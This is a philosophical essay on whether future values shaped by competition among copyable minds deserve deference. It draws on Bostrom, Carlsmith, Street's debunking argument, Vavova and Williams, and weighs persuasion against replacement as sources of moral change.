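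Easy copying makes competition stronger. Bostrom notes that incomes rise only while the economy grows faster than the population, and a population of emulated minds could double within days. Unless something limited copying, incomes would soon fall to what a mind needs to keep running. But exact copying could also protect values, because a society could check that each copy was identical to the original before running it. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that people could also preserve whole minds and consult them about later choices. Bostrom doubts that such checks would be enough, because some people alive now would happily give up their leisure to multiply, and their exact copies would too.

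He therefore thinks that societies would have to change economic incentives, for example by taxing the hiring of modules and using the money to support minds that still enjoy their lives. But a country that did this alone would fall behind countries that didn't, so he concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution. A singleton could be a dictatorship, a democratic world government, a stable alliance or even a moral code that people everywhere enforced.

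Carlsmith agrees that the best futures probably need limits on competition, but he is alarmed by the means of imposing them. Rulers with enough power to prevent dangerous values from arising could also prevent better ones, and they might leave the world stagnant or tyrannical. He compares them to Cronus, the Greek god who ate his children so that none could overthrow him.

Waiting to set limits is also risky, because selection changes who would have to agree to them. In the worked example, 99% of the population could vote at the start to restrain the minority that multiplies faster. After 96 rounds, or eight years if a round takes a month, those voters would make up only 1% of the population.

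## Does a difference in causes break the parallel between past and future?

Suppose that competition settles our descendants' values, as it might among agents who can copy themselves. According to step 3 of the argument, we stand to those descendants as our ancestors stood to us. Someone who believes that people reasoned their way to better values in the past will deny this, because the past would then tell us about reasoning while the future depended on selection. But selection may have produced many of our own values too. Past change may or may not have been an improvement, and selection may or may not have driven it, which gives four cases:

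| | Selection drove past change | Something else drove past change |
|---|---|---|
| **Past change was an improvement** | The parallel holds, and the record gives some reason to trust selected values. | The parallel breaks. The record concerns a different process and says little about selected values. |
| **Past change was not an improvement** | The parallel holds but counts against our descendants' values. Our ancestors had good reason to condemn us, and we probably have good reason to condemn our descendants. | Our ancestors had good reason to condemn us, so step 2 fails. The record says little about selected values. |

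These entries concern the track-record version. The consistency version doesn't depend on values having improved, so only the columns are relevant to it. Its defender can ask why the cause of a change should affect anyone's right to prevent it. One answer is that preventing persuasion interferes with people who are making up their own minds, whereas nobody chooses the result of selection. For example, limiting how many copies an employer may run could stop a value from becoming dominant without stopping anyone from adopting it.

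History has examples of all four cases. When farming kingdoms absorbed their neighbours, the fall in deaths by violence was an improvement, but slavery also spread. British abolition was an improvement that people argued for and chose. The weakening of the extended family, if it was a loss, seems to have been caused more by wealth than by selection. A forecast about selected values should rely mainly on the two farming examples, but they come from a single transition and only one was an improvement, which is too little evidence to show that selected values are usually improvements.

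Even a longer run of improvements might have been luck. Musschenga and Meynen (2017) describe an architect who changes a design at random and happens to make it better. They deny that he has made progress, because his changes improved the design only by chance. A client who liked the house would still be unwise to hire him for the next one.

### Which processes deserve trust?

The case for a break is that we should defer to processes that tend to improve values, and the passage of time alone isn't one of them. A similar question arises about a single person's beliefs. Under Bas van Fraassen's Reflection principle, a person should treat her future self as an expert. But if she knows that a drug will make her certain tomorrow that she can fly, she shouldn't start believing it today. In *Distorted Reflection*, Briggs (2009) therefore limits the principle to people who are certain that they will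 revise their beliefs correctly in response to true evidence.

Nobody can be certain of that about a whole society over several centuries. Still, the drug shows what to look for. A later verdict is evidence that a value is good only if people would have been less likely to reach it had the value been bad. Bayes' rule, which says how evidence should change a probability, makes this exact:

odds after learning of the approval = odds before × P(approval if good) ÷ P(approval if bad)

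Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50% chance that a life without privacy is good. If her descendants would come to approve of it with 80% probability if it is good and 20% if it isn't, learning that they approve should raise her confidence to 80%. But if employers will make copies of workers who don't mind being watched, whether or not such a life is good, her descendants are equally likely to approve in either case. Her confidence should then stay at 50%, even if ten billion people approve.

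Karnofsky and the commenter who posted the graph of random walks had a similar exchange. Karnofsky doesn't think morality is objective, but he cares greatly what a future version of himself who had reflected and learned more would think of his choices. The commenter warned that Karnofsky's actual future self might instead have absorbed propaganda and reflected mainly to excuse himself. The commenter thought a person can usually expect to do better than that, but a society can't count on it. Karnofsky answered that he asks what he would think after doing the sorts of things he expects to lead to progress, and that he had never proposed to defer to whatever he would later think. The commenter agreed that this was different, and said they would change their position a great deal if they learned that a future society had reached some conclusion by a trustworthy process.

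The commenter also sketched a model in which a process produces good changes for a while and then bad ones. In this model, norms spread partly because they sound good and feel good to believe, and partly because they help people solve practical problems such as growing crops, make people happier, or are held by people who have more children. In farming villages, sounding good mattered much less than the other three. As people grew richer, it came to matter more, and having children came to matter less. On this account, hostility to gay people once spread because it led families to have more children, and it declined when people began to gain more status by saying things that sounded kind. The commenter offered this decline as a good change but had no example of a bad one, and thinks the model is probably wrong in many ways.

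Pressure toward tact might improve a culture at first and harm it later. As a culture gives more weight to what sounds kind, people may first stop humiliating the weak in public, which is a clear gain. If the same pressure continues, an engineer may hesitate to tell a colleague that his bridge is unsafe. What sounds kind is at first a good guide to what helps people, but it becomes a worse guide the harder the culture pursues it. Suppose that the total benefit after x steps in this direction is 4x − x². It rises to 3 after one step and 4 after two, then falls to 3 after three and 0 after four. Someone who looked back after two steps would see only improvements, although the next two steps would cancel them.

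So even if selection improved values in the past, we would need to know why before trusting it again. The commenter admits having no clear idea which processes are trustworthy, or which of them produced the good changes of the past. Karnofsky says that by "progress" he means roughly the changes he endorses and wants more of, but the farmer of 1700 could define it the same way. The farmer might trust a future that people reached through prayer and the study of scripture, and consider our minds thoroughly corrupted by propaganda.

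The farmer and the modern reader could still agree that an employer who copies whichever workers earn the most is not finding out how people should live. Hanson could reply that competition at least shows which values can last. That is worth knowing, but a value can last because it keeps people obedient, which doesn't show that people should live by it.

### A debunking argument aimed at both generations

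One argument that the parallel holds is that a value's origin doesn't settle its worth. Parents love their children largely because people who neglected theirs left fewer descendants, and hardly anyone thinks less of the love because of this. Similarly, our descendants' values could be good even if selection produced them. But a value's origin can still affect how confident someone should be in it. A hypnotist might give a man a true belief about an American president, but once the man learns where the belief came from, he has no reason to trust it unless he checks it.

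If natural selection is like the hypnotist, we have the same problem as our descendants. Sharon Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) makes a debunking argument against realists, who hold that some things are good or bad independently of anyone's attitudes. She starts from the premise that natural selection greatly influenced what people value. In her view, this influence was indirect: selection favoured basic tendencies, such as an urge to protect one's young, and people's considered judgements developed from these. If humans had evolved more like lions, men might often have felt called upon to kill other men's children, and the mothers might not have held it against them.

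A realist has to say whether selection's influence on our values had any connection with the truth about value. If it had none, Street argues, then trusting our values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. We might arrive, but only by luck. The realist may answer that reflection has corrected our values. Street replies that people can examine some of their values only by relying on others. If selection distorted all of them, then the values people rely on to correct the rest are distorted too.

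The realist can instead say there was a connection, because ancestors who could perceive what was truly valuable survived more often. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and thinks a simpler one is better. People who felt they should care for their children did so, and therefore left more descendants, whether or not the feeling was correct. The simpler hypothesis also explains why people tend to treat outsiders worse than members of their own group. A theory that our ancestors perceived moral truths has trouble explaining this tendency, which many people now think is wrong. Street concludes that realism is mistaken and that value depends on the attitudes of those who do the valuing.

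She adds that another cause could replace natural selection in the argument if it had shaped enough of our values and the best explanation of its effects didn't involve independent truths about value. Wealth and conquest might both qualify. A realist who dismisses our descendants' values because selection produced them must therefore explain why the same reasoning doesn't apply to the realist's own values.

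One leading reply is that selection led people towards true beliefs about value, even though it didn't favour those beliefs for being true. Skarsaune, in *Darwin and Moral Realism*, starts from the claim that pleasure is usually good for the person who feels it, and pain usually bad. Evolution got our ancestors to pursue food, friends and their children's welfare by making these pleasant, and people came to value what they enjoyed. If the claim about pleasure is true, evolution both made these things good for people and led people to value them. If it is false, most of our beliefs about value are probably false too, but Skarsaune thinks realists should accept that in any case. Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, gives a similar explanation from the assumption that survival is good. Street objects that such replies assume the very beliefs her argument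 calls into question.

If Skarsaune's reply works, it also protects some of our descendants' values. Suppose employers copied workers who enjoyed constant work. Those workers would believe, often correctly, that their work was good for them. But this wouldn't show that a world full of them was better than one whose people also enjoyed leisure, because the claim about pleasure concerns only what is good for the person who feels it. The reply also depends on selection working through pleasure and pain, so on Skarsaune's account past and future selection could differ in a way that matters. If competition came to favour agents that pursued their goals without feeling anything, their success would give us no reason to think the goals worth pursuing.

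In *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, the philosopher Katia Vavova argues that a debunking argument is potentially stronger the less it attacks. To say that selection led people away from the truth about morality, we have to know something about that truth. For example, we can tell that an inherited suspicion of people who look different is a bad guide because we already believe that racial discrimination is wrong. If we set aside all our moral beliefs, we can no longer say that the useful ones differ from the true ones, and the argument defeats itself.

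We can therefore criticise particular selected values without attacking our own. Suppose that future firms abandoned workers who fell ill, and that the practice spread because it was profitable. We could object by appealing to our belief that people should help the sick, which our criticism doesn't call into question. Our descendants could criticise us in the same way, perhaps by pointing out that our indifference to farm animals is convenient for people who like cheap meat. In either case, the value's origin might add little to the objection. Vavova gives the example of studies in which people preferred job applicants with typically white names to otherwise identical applicants with typically black ones. We know that something has gone wrong because a name is irrelevant to the job, and we don't need a theory of how the preference evolved.

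She also argues that a disagreement should generally worry us more if the other person shares most of our beliefs. Someone who differs from us only about abortion gives us more reason to reconsider our view of it than a psychopath who rejects all our moral views. By the same reasoning, descendants who kept most of our values and condemned one of our practices would deserve a careful hearing. If they shared almost none of our values, their approval of their own society would give us little reason to think well of it.

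### Persuasion and replacement

We can also distinguish changes in values by whether people changed their minds or were replaced by others. Imagine two futures without privacy. In the first, people gave it up after a long debate convinced them that secrecy mostly protected violent husbands and corrupt officials. In the second, nobody changed their mind, but people who didn't object to being watched made more copies of themselves until hardly anyone else was left. Daily life is the same in both. A present-day defender of privacy can examine the reasons that persuaded people in the first future, and she may come to accept them. She has no such reasons to examine in the second, though she may still find something to admire in how its people live.

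The philosopher Bernard Williams, in *Philosophy as a Humanistic Discipline*, sets a stricter test. He calls the explanation of a change "vindicatory" if it gives people who hold the earlier outlook, as well as those who hold the later one, reason to see the change as an improvement. Changes in scientific theory often pass this test, because the later theory typically explains the observations that supported the earlier one and shows that the earlier one was correct within limits.

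He thinks the rise of liberal values doesn't pass this test. Liberals and defenders of the old European order of kings and ranks would have had to agree on some aim that liberal ideas served better, and he sees little reason to think they did until late in the process. Their ideas of freedom and reason were also changing. In his view, liberals did not necessarily win by argument. Moran (2016) explains that anyone who thinks liberal ideas did more than displace the older ones must face the fact that liberal ways of arguing belong to the outlook that won.

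This seems right about inherited rank, but less so about slavery. In 1688, the Germantown settlers protested slavery by appealing to the rule that people should treat others as they would like to be treated. Slaveholders heard the same rule in church, so they had reason to see abolition as an improvement by a standard they already professed, even if most refused to see it that way.

The main problem with using persuasion as the dividing line is that much past change also came by replacement. Farmers outnumbered foragers, and a good deal of modern change happened as the young replaced the old. If being outnumbered is no evidence about whose values are better, we can't take much comfort in people with our values having become the majority.

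We can partly meet this difficulty by asking why the new people held the new values. An English girl growing up in 1800 had no earlier opinion of slavery to give up, but she could hear both sides and find one more convincing. Her grandfather's death shifted average opinion without changing anyone's mind, but argument helps explain why her generation disagreed with his. By contrast, the opinions of a copied adult mind could become common simply because somebody ran more copies. To tell the two kinds of replacement apart, we can ask whether the value would have spread just as far if the reasons for it had been bad.

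Some of our own values would probably fail this test. Another commenter in the discussion with Karnofsky suspects that morality is mostly conformity. They imagine waking from a simulation to learn that nobody in the real world accepts gay marriage, and doubt that their own support for it would last long. When people change their minds, they may only be following their neighbours. If we apply the test to our descendants, we have to apply it to ourselves too, and be less confident in values that spread through conformity.

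Williams doesn't think an unflattering history should weaken our commitment to our values. He argues that the same history formed both us and our outlook, and that it disappoints us only if we imagine ourselves as pure intellects who could have chosen among all possible outlooks. We can identify with the process that led to our values because we identify with its result. We can't identify with a future in which people have abandoned our central values, such as the belief that everyone deserves equal consideration. We might understand how people could get there, but ethically we could see it only as "retrogression, or desolation, or loss".

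If he is right, the past and the future differ for us whatever causes the changes. But they differed in the same way for the farmer, who could identify with the Reformation that had produced his church and see only loss in a future in which people stopped attending it. This helps explain why people find their descendants' values harder to accept than the changes that produced their own, but it doesn't show that any generation judges the future correctly.

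### If values are objective, and if they aren't

Rini (2015) observes that questions about whether there are objective moral facts stop seeming remote once we think about the moral future. A moral realist, who believes there are such facts, wants to know whether a process brings people's values closer to them. She values persuasion because good reasons tend to do this, and she doesn't object to replacement as such. If people with worse values died out and people with better ones took over, the world's values would have improved even though nobody had learned anything. But she has little reason to expect this from selection for profit or growth, so she will probably think the parallel fails between past changes that came from reasoning and future changes that will come from competition.

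She first has to explain to Street why she trusts her own values. If she answers as Skarsaune does, she will have to accept some of her descendants' values too. Even learning that all of their values were correct might not settle what she should do. *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* (Clarke-Doane 2026), a response to a recent defence of realism, argues that knowing the facts about what we ought to do still leaves us to decide what to do.

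Someone who thinks that value depends on attitudes will worry less about where her own values came from. Street describes one such view, on which a person has a reason to do something if she would still think so after testing all her values against one another. Selection gave her the values she started with, but if there is no independent truth about value, it can't have led her away from one. The same is true of her descendants. If they would still prefer constant work after examining all their values, and she would still prefer a life with rest and privacy, neither side has made a mistake.

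The difference between persuasion and replacement matters more to someone who thinks value depends on attitudes than it does to a realist. An argument that would persuade her may show her what her existing values already implied. But she learns nothing about her own values from merely being outnumbered, so she has no reason to defer to the majority. She still can't ignore debunking arguments altogether. Vavova's *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision* presents a version that doesn't assume realism and threatens anyone who thinks morality is about more than reproductive success, including many who share her view of value.

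Karnofsky takes a position between these two that he calls quasi-realism. He compares morality to taste in art, which he considers subjective, though he thinks people can improve it. Someone who shares his view could learn from a friend who came to love a painting after years of looking at it, but would learn much less from hearing that the painting's admirers had more children than its critics.
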